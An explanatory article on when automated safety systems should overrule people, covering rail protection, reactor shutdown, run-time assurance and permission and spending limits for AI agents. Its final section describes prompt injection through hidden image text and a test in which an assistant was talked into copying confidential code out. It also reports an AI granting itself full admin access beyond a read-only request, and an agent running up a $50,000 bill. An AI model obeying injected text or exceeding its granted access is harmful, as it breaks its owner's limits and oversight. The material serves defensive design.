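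## When the machine should overrule the person

Train protection systems apply the brakes whether or not the driver agrees, and the driver usually cannot release them until the train has stopped or a fixed time has passed. Pilots, by contrast, can override an autopilot. The argument for giving the machine priority is that people sometimes cannot tell they are making a mistake. A driver who has missed a yellow signal believes the line ahead is clear. If the brakes then come on, the system will seem faulty to the driver, who would in good faith use an override, if there were one, just before a red signal.

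These mistakes are common even among trained drivers. RSSB, Britain's rail safety and standards body, counted 306 trains that passed a red signal without permission in 2024/25, 6% more than in the previous year. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a train can also reach a safe state almost anywhere by stopping on its track, because the signals hold back the trains behind it.

### How train protection works

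A train moving at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. At 40 metres per second (89 mph) and 0.8 metres per second squared, that is 1,000 metres, often further than the driver can see. The protection therefore has to act well before the train reaches the danger.

Britain uses two linked systems. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) explains them in detail. The older one, the Automatic Warning System (AWS), sounds a horn in the cab about 180 metres before a signal that is not green. If the driver doesn't press a button within about 2.7 seconds, AWS applies the brakes. But a driver can press the button out of habit and carry on at full speed.

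The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which railways began fitting to trains in 2002, closes part of this gap:

1. For higher-risk signals, engineers calculate how fast a train can approach the red signal and still stop within a safe distance beyond it. They place two radio transmitters between the rails at a suitable point on the approach.
2. The first transmitter starts a timer on the train. If the train reaches the second before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and the brakes come on.
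3. Another pair of transmitters, at the signal itself, triggers the brakes on any train that passes it at red.
4. The brakes stay on for 59 seconds after the driver acknowledges them.

With a one-second timer, for example, transmitters 20 metres apart will detect any train going faster than 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph.

TPWS checks a train's speed only at these points, while the European Train Control System (ETCS) checks it continuously. The ETCS on-board computer predicts how the train would slow under emergency braking, given its brakes and the slope of the track. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) describes how the computer works out several limits from this prediction, called the braking curve. The table uses invented figures for the train above and assumes the driver does nothing.

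| Distance to the stopping point | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1,480 m | The display tells the driver to start braking |
| 1,280 m | The permitted speed falls below the train's speed |
| 1,200 m | A warning sounds |
| 1,120 m | ETCS commands the emergency brake |
| 1,000 m | The brakes reach full force |
| 0 m | The train stops |

The driver has nine seconds between the first message and the emergency brake, and can avoid the intervention by braking within that time. ETCS does not "bypass the human in charge", in the agency's words, until 1,120 metres.

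The calculation assumes less braking than the train normally achieves, because brake parts vary and wet rails reduce grip. If the designers could count on only 0.6 metres per second squared, every point in the table would move back by 333 metres. This caution has a drawback. *ETCS Braking curves*, from the Czech signalling supplier AŽD, found that ETCS can intervene when a train is already braking gently and would stop short of its target anyway.

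The American system, Positive Train Control (PTC), also calculates warning and braking curves continuously, using the train's weight, its speed and a track database. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), PTC first warns the driver and then applies the ordinary brakes, adding the emergency brakes if necessary. Nobody can cancel the braking, and the driver can release the brakes only after the train has fully stopped.

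### How many accidents it prevents

Congress required positive train control (PTC) after a 2008 collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* lists four kinds of accident that PTC should prevent: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position. Between 1969 and 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board investigated 154 accidents that it judged PTC would have prevented.

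That figure shows how large the problem was, but it does not measure how well the installed system performs. The NTSB had campaigned for PTC for decades and judged each case with hindsight. Railroads did not have PTC working on all 57,536 required route miles until December 2020.

Britain has used TPWS for longer. In 2024/25, RSSB's measure of the risk from passed red signals was 52% of its 2006 level, even though the number of such incidents had risen for four years. This pattern fits a system that does little to stop drivers from missing signals but often stops the train before it hits anything. Better signalling and driver training probably account for some of the fall in risk.

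A protection system can command the brakes in time and the train may still slide past its stopping point, because the system cannot create grip between the wheels and the rails. In October 2024 two passenger trains collided near Talerddig in Wales, killing one person. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) called it the first fatal collision between trains in more than 25 years, and described widely varying grip as an inherent problem for railways.

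### Reactor shutdown and the completion rule

A scram, or rapid reactor shutdown, stops the chain reaction by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. In a typical pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. When the protection system detects a dangerous condition, it opens switches called trip breakers, which cut power to the magnets so that the rods fall in. A loss of electricity therefore shuts the reactor down instead of disabling the protection.

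IEEE 603, the US engineering standard for nuclear safety systems, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells the agency's reviewers to look for a "seal-in", a circuit that keeps the action going after the signal that started it has disappeared.

Suppose low pressure in the cooling system triggers an emergency valve that takes 15 seconds to open. After 5 seconds, the first water arrives and the pressure briefly recovers. Without a seal-in, the valve would close, the pressure would fall again, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely. With a seal-in, the valve opens fully and stays open until an operator deliberately resets it. A seal-in keeps a protective function on with the same kind of latch that the redesigned MCAS uses to keep a doubtful function off.

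The completion rule also applies when a person starts the action. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* said so in 1973 and added that manual initiation should depend on as little equipment as possible.

Ten years later, on 22 and 25 February 1983, both trip breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open automatically, and operators used that manual control to shut the reactor down both times. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the failures to worn, poorly maintained relays. The manual control succeeded because it also operated a second device on each breaker. The machine should therefore have priority over the person only when shutting the reactor down. Either should be able to start a shutdown, and neither should be able to interrupt it easily.

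### Wootton Bassett: a bypass that disabled too much

On 7 March 2015 the steam locomotive *Tangmere* was hauling 13 coaches towards Wootton Bassett Junction in Wiltshire. The driver, who had more than 50 years of railway experience, was leaning out of the side window because steam and smoke obscured the windscreen. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) horn sounded for a temporary speed restriction. The driver took 4.1 seconds to respond, which was too long, so the system applied the brakes.

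The rules required the driver to stop and call the signaller. Instead, the fireman opened a valve, the AWS isolating cock, which released the brakes after about 12 seconds. During those seconds the horn sounded again, this time for a yellow signal. The driver acknowledged the horn within half a second but did not notice the signal, possibly because of the activity in the cab.

The isolating cock had also cut TPWS off from the brakes. The train passed a 45 mph speed check at about 53 mph, and TPWS correctly triggered a brake demand, but the brakes did not apply. The driver finally saw the red signal and braked, and the train stopped 550 metres beyond it, across the junction. Another passenger train had cleared the junction 44 seconds before *Tangmere* passed the signal. RAIB calculated that with a working TPWS, the train would still have overrun the signal by about 420 metres but would have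 stopped clear of the other train's path.

Neither the driver nor the fireman fully understood that the cock disabled TPWS as well, and the indicators in the cab kept working normally. A bypass should disable only the function that is causing trouble, and it should be obvious to everyone nearby that the protection is off.

Crews had come to treat the protection as a nuisance because it sometimes applied the brakes when there was no danger. This happened when drivers missed the horn over the noise in the cab. Horns of this kind produced 90 to 95 decibels, while RAIB measured noise of up to 91 decibels in the cab of another steam locomotive, and the operating company got broadly similar results on *Tangmere*. A steam train is slow to start again, and crews worried about delaying other trains. RAIB had recordings from only three earlier days of main-line running, and crews had bypassed the brakes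 on two of them.

### Three Mile Island: a misleading measurement

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor made an emergency shutdown within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the command to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

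Emergency cooling pumps started automatically after about two minutes. The operators soon cut the flow sharply because the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the top of the cooling system, was rising. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, since they would then lose control of the pressure. The level gauge was working, but steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the tank. The reactor was short of water despite the high level in the tank, and about half the core melted.

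The completion rule alone would not have prevented this, because IEEE 603 allows operators to intervene deliberately. A more useful safeguard would let them reduce a protective action only when independent measurements agree that it has done its job. The NRC's guidance recommends direct measurements where practical, and proof that any indirect measurement is valid in every event the system must handle. Neither the valve light nor the tank level met that standard. After the accident, US regulators told plants of this type to keep emergency cooling running until temperature and pressure showed that the water was safely below boiling.

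### Chernobyl: a shutdown that could add power

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. They had disconnected the emergency cooling system. They had also blocked the automatic shutdown that should have followed when the turbine stopped, so that they could repeat the test if necessary. Many accounts treat these bypasses as the main cause of the disaster.

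The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group revised its earlier account in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), known as INSAG-7, giving more weight to the reactor's design. Each shutdown rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a graphite section below it. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the descending graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, power there could increase before the absorbing section arrived. The rods were also slow, taking nearly 20 seconds to go all the way in.

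An operator pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40, and three seconds later alarms showed that power was rising too fast. The plant's log recorded "severe shocks" and rods that had stopped partway. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes a continuing debate about whether the rods started the surge or water was already boiling in the core as the pumps slowed. Either way, the shutdown system could not reliably make the reactor safe. If the operators had left the automatic shutdown in place, it would have inserted the same rods about half a minute earlier, so it might not have prevented the explosion.

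The danger was greatest with nearly all the rods raised. The plant's limits were set as an equivalent number of inserted rods. Below 26, the chief engineer had to authorise continued operation, and below 15, staff had to shut the reactor down. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and similar plants thought the limits were for controlling how power was distributed through the core. They did not know that breaking the limit could make the shutdown itself dangerous. Designers must show that a protective action works from every condition the machine could be in, including those the rules forbid, and must tell operators what each limit is for.

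### Who should win

These cases support letting the machine override the person when its action leads to a known safe state and a needless intervention has only minor consequences. The person should keep final authority when no such state exists.

The reasoning can be put in numbers. Let *q* be the chance that the machine is right when it and the person disagree. If the machine always wins, the average cost of a disagreement is (1 − *q*)*T*, where *T* is the cost of a needless intervention. If the person always wins, it is *qA*, where *A* is the cost of the accident that the machine would have prevented. The machine should win when:

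*q*/(1 − *q*) > *T*/*A*

Suppose a needless train stop costs £5,000 in delays and a collision costs £50 million. The machine should then overrule the driver if it is right in more than about 1 disagreement in 10,000. The threshold is much higher for an automatic function that pushes an aircraft's nose down too strongly for the pilot to counter. Pilots can usually recover without help, so suppose a mistaken push is 100 times as harmful as failing to push when the aircraft really is near a stall. The function must then be right in more than 99% of disagreements. The original MCAS, which relied on one sensor, could not have met that standard.

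A protection may be right nearly every time it acts and still be wrong in most of the cases where an alert operator objects, because those cases are not a representative sample of its actions. Designers need evidence about these disagreements in particular.

The rule is also not absolute. It may be right to give a machine priority for a few seconds even when there is no safe state, as with automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft.

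### When stopping is not safe

A collision on 19 June 2026 calls into question the assumption that a stopped train is safe. A passenger train from Nottingham to London stopped unexpectedly near Elstow in Bedfordshire after an emergency brake application. A train from Corby passed the red signal behind it at 58 mph, sped up and began to brake only 10 seconds before hitting it. The Corby train's driver died and more than 160 passengers were hurt (White, *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*). Investigators are still examining why the train passed the signal. Their interim findings also include alarms that people did not recognise (Hutchinson, 2026, *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings*).

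Whatever applied its brakes, the first train was safe after stopping only as long as the next one obeyed its signal. Every needless stop therefore carries a small risk of a collision, which the calculation should include in *T*. If one needless stop in a million led to a £50 million collision, this would add an average of £50 to each needless stop, far too little to change the answer. The accident is a better argument for stronger protection on the following train and fewer false stops than for letting drivers cancel emergency braking.

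A fire in a tunnel is a harder case for the rule. If a passenger pulls the emergency handle, stopping at once may trap everyone in smoke, while driving on to the next station or the open air may save them. Many trains therefore let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake until the train reaches a suitable place. This fits the rule, because a burning train stopped in a tunnel is not in a safe state. Designers have to work out the safe state for each place and situation instead of assigning the machine a single one.

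### Controlled bypasses

Staff sometimes need to disable a protection to test it, repair it or move a train past a signal that has failed at red. If they have no authorised way to do this, they will find an unauthorised one. A controlled bypass is harder to misuse and easier to notice.

**Approval by a second person.** The NRC's guidance allows only qualified staff to access bypasses, and they must first get the control room operator's permission. The second person should have different information and a different incentive from the person requesting the bypass. At Wootton Bassett two people took part in the bypass, but both wanted to avoid a delay. The signaller, who knew where the other trains were, would have been a much better check. When a signal has failed, the driver already gets the signaller's permission before using the temporary TPWS override to pass it. The chief engineer's approval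 at Chernobyl was a weaker control, because nobody at the plant knew the full reason for the limit.

Suppose a protection fails on 1 demand in 200. If workers bypass it for two eight-hour shifts a year, it will be unavailable or fail on about 1 demand in 150. If they forget to restore it for five weeks, the figure becomes 1 in 10, and the protection drops by at least one integrity level. The NRC therefore requires some bypasses to end automatically. For example, a reactor starts up at low pressure, so operators have to block the low-pressure trip at first. Once the pressure is high enough for the trip to matter, the system must remove the block itself.

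Safety equipment in nuclear plants typically sits behind locked panel doors with alarms, and the control room displays which protections are off. On the locomotive *Tangmere*, the crew could easily reach the isolating cock that bypassed the protection while the train was moving. A plastic seal was supposed to reveal its use, but most crew members who knew the locomotive had never seen one in place. Staff also did not record the seals' numbers, so nobody could tell from a broken seal when the bypass had happened or who was responsible.

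**Log review.** The isolating cock channel on *Tangmere*'s data recorder had not worked for at least ten months. RAIB could still identify bypasses from the other channels. The operating company could have done the same, but it looked at the recordings only after an incident. The rail regulator's summary of its prosecution of the company (ORR, 2016) says the company lacked appropriate procedures, training and monitoring to stop staff from deliberately misusing TPWS.

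Regular reviews should also record how often people ask for a bypass and why. A rise in requests may mean that staff have become careless, or that the protection intervenes too often when nothing is wrong. On *Tangmere*, tighter control of the isolating cock would have dealt with only half of the problem, because the drivers also needed a warning they could hear above the engine.

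## Supervising a controller that cannot be verified

A train protection system supervises a driver whose judgement nobody can prove correct. Engineers use the same arrangement for software that is too complex to verify, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. They leave that software in charge and add a monitor, simple enough to check thoroughly, that intervenes before a mistake becomes irreversible. They call this run-time assurance because the monitor checks the software while it is running.

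Testing the complex software is rarely enough. To show with 95% confidence that it meets aviation's standard of about one failure in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer relying only on flight tests would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years, and the test would have to start again if the network were retrained.

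*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) advises using a simple controller alone if it can do the whole job, since a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers. Run-time assurance is worthwhile when the simple controller can keep the system safe but cannot do the job well.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, Simplex, began as a way to update industrial software without stopping the plant. The usual protection against faults was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi pointed out in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) that this does not help if every copy contains the same design error. Majority voting also makes upgrades awkward, because the old version outvotes the new one until most of the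 computers have been upgraded, and from then on a faulty new version would control the plant.

Simplex uses two different controllers that do not have to agree:

- A complex controller normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody has verified it.
- A backup controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- A monitor, which engineers have also verified, switches to the backup while the backup can still recover.

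Lui Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two programs that sort lists, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proven. The fast program may rearrange the items but not change them. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting, so the answer is correct however bad the fast program is.

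There may be no quick way to tell whether a command to a vehicle is the right one. The monitor therefore checks only whether the backup could still recover after the vehicle carries out the command. Simplex allows poor commands as long as the backup can recover from them.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight control software is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses rules developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions the older rules can handle.

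The complex controller must not be able to corrupt the backup or deprive it of computing time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three parts share a computer, an operating system crash could stop them all. A car has the same common-cause problem if its brake override runs in the software task that controls the throttle. One solution Sha describes is to build the backup into a separate chip.

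### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains every condition from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. It is smaller than the set of currently safe conditions. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle is travelling towards a wall at speed *v*, and its brakes can slow it at a rate *b*. The brakes take effect a time *τ* after the monitor switches to the backup. At constant speed during that delay, the vehicle is recoverable if its distance from the wall, *d*, satisfies:

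*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*)

However, the complex controller may be accelerating when the monitor switches, and the vehicle will keep accelerating until the brakes act. If its greatest acceleration is *A*, the condition becomes:

*d* ≥ *vτ* + *Aτ*²/2 + (*v* + *Aτ*)²/(2*b*)

The table uses invented values: braking of 2 metres per second squared, a delay of half a second and acceleration of up to 1 metre per second squared.

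| Speed | Distance needed with no delay | With the delay | With the delay and acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.7 m |
| 4 m/s | 4.0 m | 6.0 m | 7.2 m |
| 6 m/s | 9.0 m | 12.0 m | 13.7 m |
| 8 m/s | 16.0 m | 20.0 m | 22.2 m |

When the vehicle is travelling at 4 metres per second, the monitor has to switch before it is within 7.2 metres of the wall. If the designers forgot the delay and set the limit at 4 metres, an accelerating vehicle would hit the wall at about 3.6 metres per second.

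The monitor also needs a margin for how far the system can move between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the system could move in one time step. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, its designers can add 0.1 seconds to the delay, which raises the 7.2 metres to 7.9.

Working out the whole recoverable set in advance may be impractical for an aircraft or a walking robot. The monitor can instead simulate the complex controller's next command, followed by the backup's recovery manoeuvre. It allows the command only if the simulated manoeuvre avoids every hazard and ends in a state the system can stay in. A road vehicle could park, for example, and an aeroplane could circle in clear air, though only until its fuel runs low.

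Checking the manoeuvre each time can replace verifying the backup beforehand. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe a design in which the backup may itself be a neural network. If the backup's latest plan fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. They proved this method safe and applied it to simulated groups of F-16s, which did not collide even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

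### Adjusting a command instead of switching controllers

Switching from acceleration to full braking is abrupt, and a system near the boundary may switch back and forth repeatedly. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a function *h* of the system's condition that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In its simplest form, the rule is:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here *α* is a positive constant that the designers choose. The safety margin *h* may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. When the margin has halved, it may shrink only half as fast, so it never drops below zero.

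For the warehouse vehicle, ignoring the delay, *h* can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). If *u* is the commanded acceleration, the margin changes at a rate of −*v* − *vu*/*b*, and the rule becomes:

*u* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

A filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the complex controller's. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 4 metres per second, *α* is 1 per second, and the complex controller commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. Each row shows the vehicle at a different distance from the wall.

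| Distance | Margin *h* | Highest permitted acceleration | Command from the filter | Command under Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 8 m | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 10 m | 6 m | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 8 m | 4 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 6 m | 2 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 4 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

The filter intervenes earlier than Simplex but more gently. A larger *α* would make it act later and more sharply.

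Sometimes no command satisfies the rule. This can happen when the safety requirements conflict with what the machine's actuators can do. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check in advance that a valid command will always exist for some systems with simple (linear) behaviour. For other cases, Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready.

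### A standard for run-time assurance

Aircraft makers traditionally use evidence gathered during development to show that software is safe. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative for complex or unverified functions. The published title covers aircraft systems in general, although an earlier one, given by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in their account of the revision, mentioned only unmanned aircraft.

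The standard moves much of the burden of proof from the complex function to the monitor and the backup, so these have to be simple enough to verify. Adding a second monitor to check the first would not solve the problem, because the second would also have to be verified.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on the F-16 since 2014, where the pilot is the controller that cannot be verified. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

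In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at more than 8 g, and the aircraft went into a dive. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. As the third call went out, Auto GCAS began the recovery, and the aircraft levelled off less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. To avoid doing harm, Auto GCAS does not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre, or when a supporting system has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

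The timing keeps unnecessary interventions rare. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, an aircraft loses about 700 feet in that time. An attentive pilot would already have pulled up, so when the system intervenes, the pilot is probably distracted, disoriented or unconscious. This is good evidence that the interventions are usually correct, and the pilot can still cancel one that is not. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

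Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below about 1 in 560 under similar conditions. By May 2016 the system had four confirmed saves. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the totals may differ only because the pages were updated at different times. These counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

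### Rules for robots and language-model agents

Researchers are now putting similar checks around AI agents. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small programming language for rules that software enforces while an agent is running. In tests, the rules prevented code-running agents from executing unsafe code, stopped hazardous actions by robots controlled by language models, and kept self-driving software within the law, all with little delay. These rules can depend on the agent's surroundings, unlike basic permission checks on tool calls. For example, a rule can stop a robot arm whenever a person is within reach.

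Another system, GuardAgent, uses a second agent to write the checking code. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that it was more than 98% accurate in tests of who may access healthcare data. That is useful, but it is a much weaker assurance than Simplex offers. If 2% of decisions were wrong and the errors were independent, GuardAgent would have about an even chance of making at least one error in 35 requests, though some errors would be needless refusals. The supervisor is also hard to verify because it relies on a language model, whereas a person can at least read a fixed set of rules before relying on it.

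Checking each action separately may also catch unsafe behaviour too late, as would a monitor that detected the wall only on contact. *ProbGuard* (2025) proposes using probabilities to predict unsafe behaviour. These predictions are less dependable than a calculated braking distance, because an agent's next actions do not follow a known physical law.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Run-time assurance covers only the hazards that designers have written into the monitor's model and that its sensors can detect. Suppose a wet floor halves the warehouse vehicle's braking. At 4 metres per second it needs 12.3 metres to stop, but the monitor still triggers the backup only 7.2 metres from the wall. The vehicle hits the wall at about 3.2 metres per second, although the monitor and backup both worked as designed. Designers can allow for poor grip, as they do for trains, but the vehicle then brakes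 earlier on a dry floor too.

The sensors may also detect the hazard too late. If they can detect a wall only within 15 metres, a vehicle travelling at 8 metres per second cannot stop in time. An authority cap of about 6 metres per second would prevent this, but it would not help with a hole in the floor that the sensors cannot detect, or with a load that falls off when the vehicle brakes hard.

When the model includes more hazards, avoiding one can conflict with avoiding another. An F-16 that pulls up to avoid the ground could climb into another aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, separate monitors are easier to verify and can deal with the most urgent danger first, but may breach a less urgent limit in doing so. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but costs more and takes longer to develop.

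*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex approach to learned software that interprets camera images or other sensor data. It builds on the practice of using different algorithms or sensor types to reduce common-cause failures.

A monitor can also account for how reliable its information is. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory system in which a camera tracked small cars that sometimes collided. After a redesign based on Simplex, the system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and also reported how certain their positions were. A car stopped when its location was too uncertain.

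## Permissions, spending caps and rate limits for AI agents

Engineers can restrict what an AI agent can access, how much it can spend and how fast it can act, even though nobody can predict its actions as reliably as a vehicle's braking distance. These restrictions are the agent's authority cap. They should be tight enough that its owner can bear the loss from its worst sequence of actions.

### Instructions and enforced limits

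The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a set format, for example naming a payment tool, an amount and a recipient. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. Most tools need a credential, such as a password or an API key (a secret string that identifies the account to use), and the agent can do anything that credential permits.

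An owner can write "never spend more than $100" in the model's prompt, and the model will usually comply. But if it complies 999 times out of 1,000, it will break the rule about 10 times in 10,000 such decisions.

An attacker can also add instructions, a technique called prompt injection. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes text hidden in an image that a web page displayed at one pixel. People could not see the text, but the model read and followed it. Models vary widely in how well they resist such attacks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from Anthropic, gives results from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to try 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. With no permission checks, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models. Even the lower rate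 matters for an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day.

The program that runs the payment tool can reject every request above $100, whatever the model has read or concluded. The limit must also be stored where the agent can't change it, because an agent that can edit the file containing its limit can raise it. Limits are safest when enforced by the bank, the service provider, or a separate gateway that holds the credential without exposing it to the agent.

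### The ledger agent

In 2026 an accounting agent at a global financial-services company ran up a bill of about $50,000 in under an hour, with no attacker involved. The company had deployed the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and had let it read and change internal billing databases. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts the case from a Mandiant report.

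The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services. It also disrupted live business transactions before anyone stopped it.

The agent needed an activation limit, like the one that stops a power-line recloser after three or four attempts. Allowing it only to read the databases and propose changes would have protected the transactions but not reduced the bill, because the failed attempts cost money whether or not they changed anything.

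### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program or agent only the permissions it needs for its current task. An agent that sorts invoices may need to read one mailbox, but it does not need to send or delete messages. This restriction limits the damage from attacks, misunderstandings and software errors.

Default permissions are often much broader. Researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, took the credentials of an agent running on Google's Vertex AI platform and found that those credentials gave read access to every storage bucket in the customer's project. Permissions can also grow after someone grants them. KPMG describes a default setting in Google Cloud that could let old API keys, which developers had published for services such as Maps, also give access to Google's AI models.

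An agent that can grant permissions can undo its own restrictions. At Anthropic, someone asked the company's model Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A separate check blocked the request. The power to grant access is therefore one of the first an owner should withhold.

A permission can also be too broad. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Mandiant test on an assistant that managed a company's code. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was part of an authorised security exercise and gave it access to an outside account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant could copy confidential code to the testers' account. A rule that allowed only the company's own GitHub account would have stopped the transfer.

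Read-only access is a sensible default because an agent can't use it to alter or delete anything. The agent can still leak what it reads if it can also send data elsewhere, so owners have to consider permissions in combination. It may be acceptable for one agent to read confidential files and another to post to a public website, but dangerous for the same agent to do both.

OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, lists misuse of legitimate tools and abuse of identity and privileges among the ten main risks for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains the accompanying principle of "least agency", which is to give an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. For example, an agent might need permission to issue refunds, but not to issue large ones unsupervised.

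### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires quickly limits how long a thief can use it. In March 2026 attackers stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 of credits. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that nobody noticed for weeks. If the key had expired after an hour, the theft would have ended much sooner, provided the attackers could not get a new one.

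Short-lived credentials also need a spending cap, because a thief can run up a large bill in a short time. KPMG reports that a three-person development team in Mexico, which normally spent $180 a month, lost more than $82,000 in 48 hours after someone stole its key, or about $1,700 an hour. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports losses of more than $100,000 in a single day, or over $4,000 an hour.

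Expiry also does little against an attacker who has taken over an active session, because the session can keep renewing its access. In a case Mandiant (2026) investigated, an attacker used a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant to collect access tokens and spread malicious software to about 100 code repositories. Mandiant recommends isolating credentials so that extensions to coding tools cannot read them directly.

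### The loss bound

Spending controls limit different quantities. A per-action cap limits the value of each action, a rate limit restricts how many actions the agent can take in a given time, and a cumulative cap limits the total. Together they set the largest possible loss:

largest loss = the smaller of *C* and *r* × *v* × *t*

Here *C* is the cumulative cap, *r* is the highest rate of actions, *v* is the most that one action can cost, and *t* is the time until someone or something stops the agent.

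The ledger agent made roughly 250 calls a minute, averaging about $3.33 each. The limits are invented, and the table assumes that this average was also the maximum and that the run lasted exactly an hour.

| Controls | *r* × *v* × *t* | *C* | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, stopped after 60 minutes | $50,000 | None | $50,000 |
| An alert, and a person stops it after 15 minutes | $12,500 | None | $12,500 |
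| 20 calls a minute, stopped after 60 minutes | $4,000 | None | $4,000 |
| Cumulative cap only | $50,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 20 calls a minute, cumulative cap, stopped after 5 minutes | $333 | $500 | $333 |

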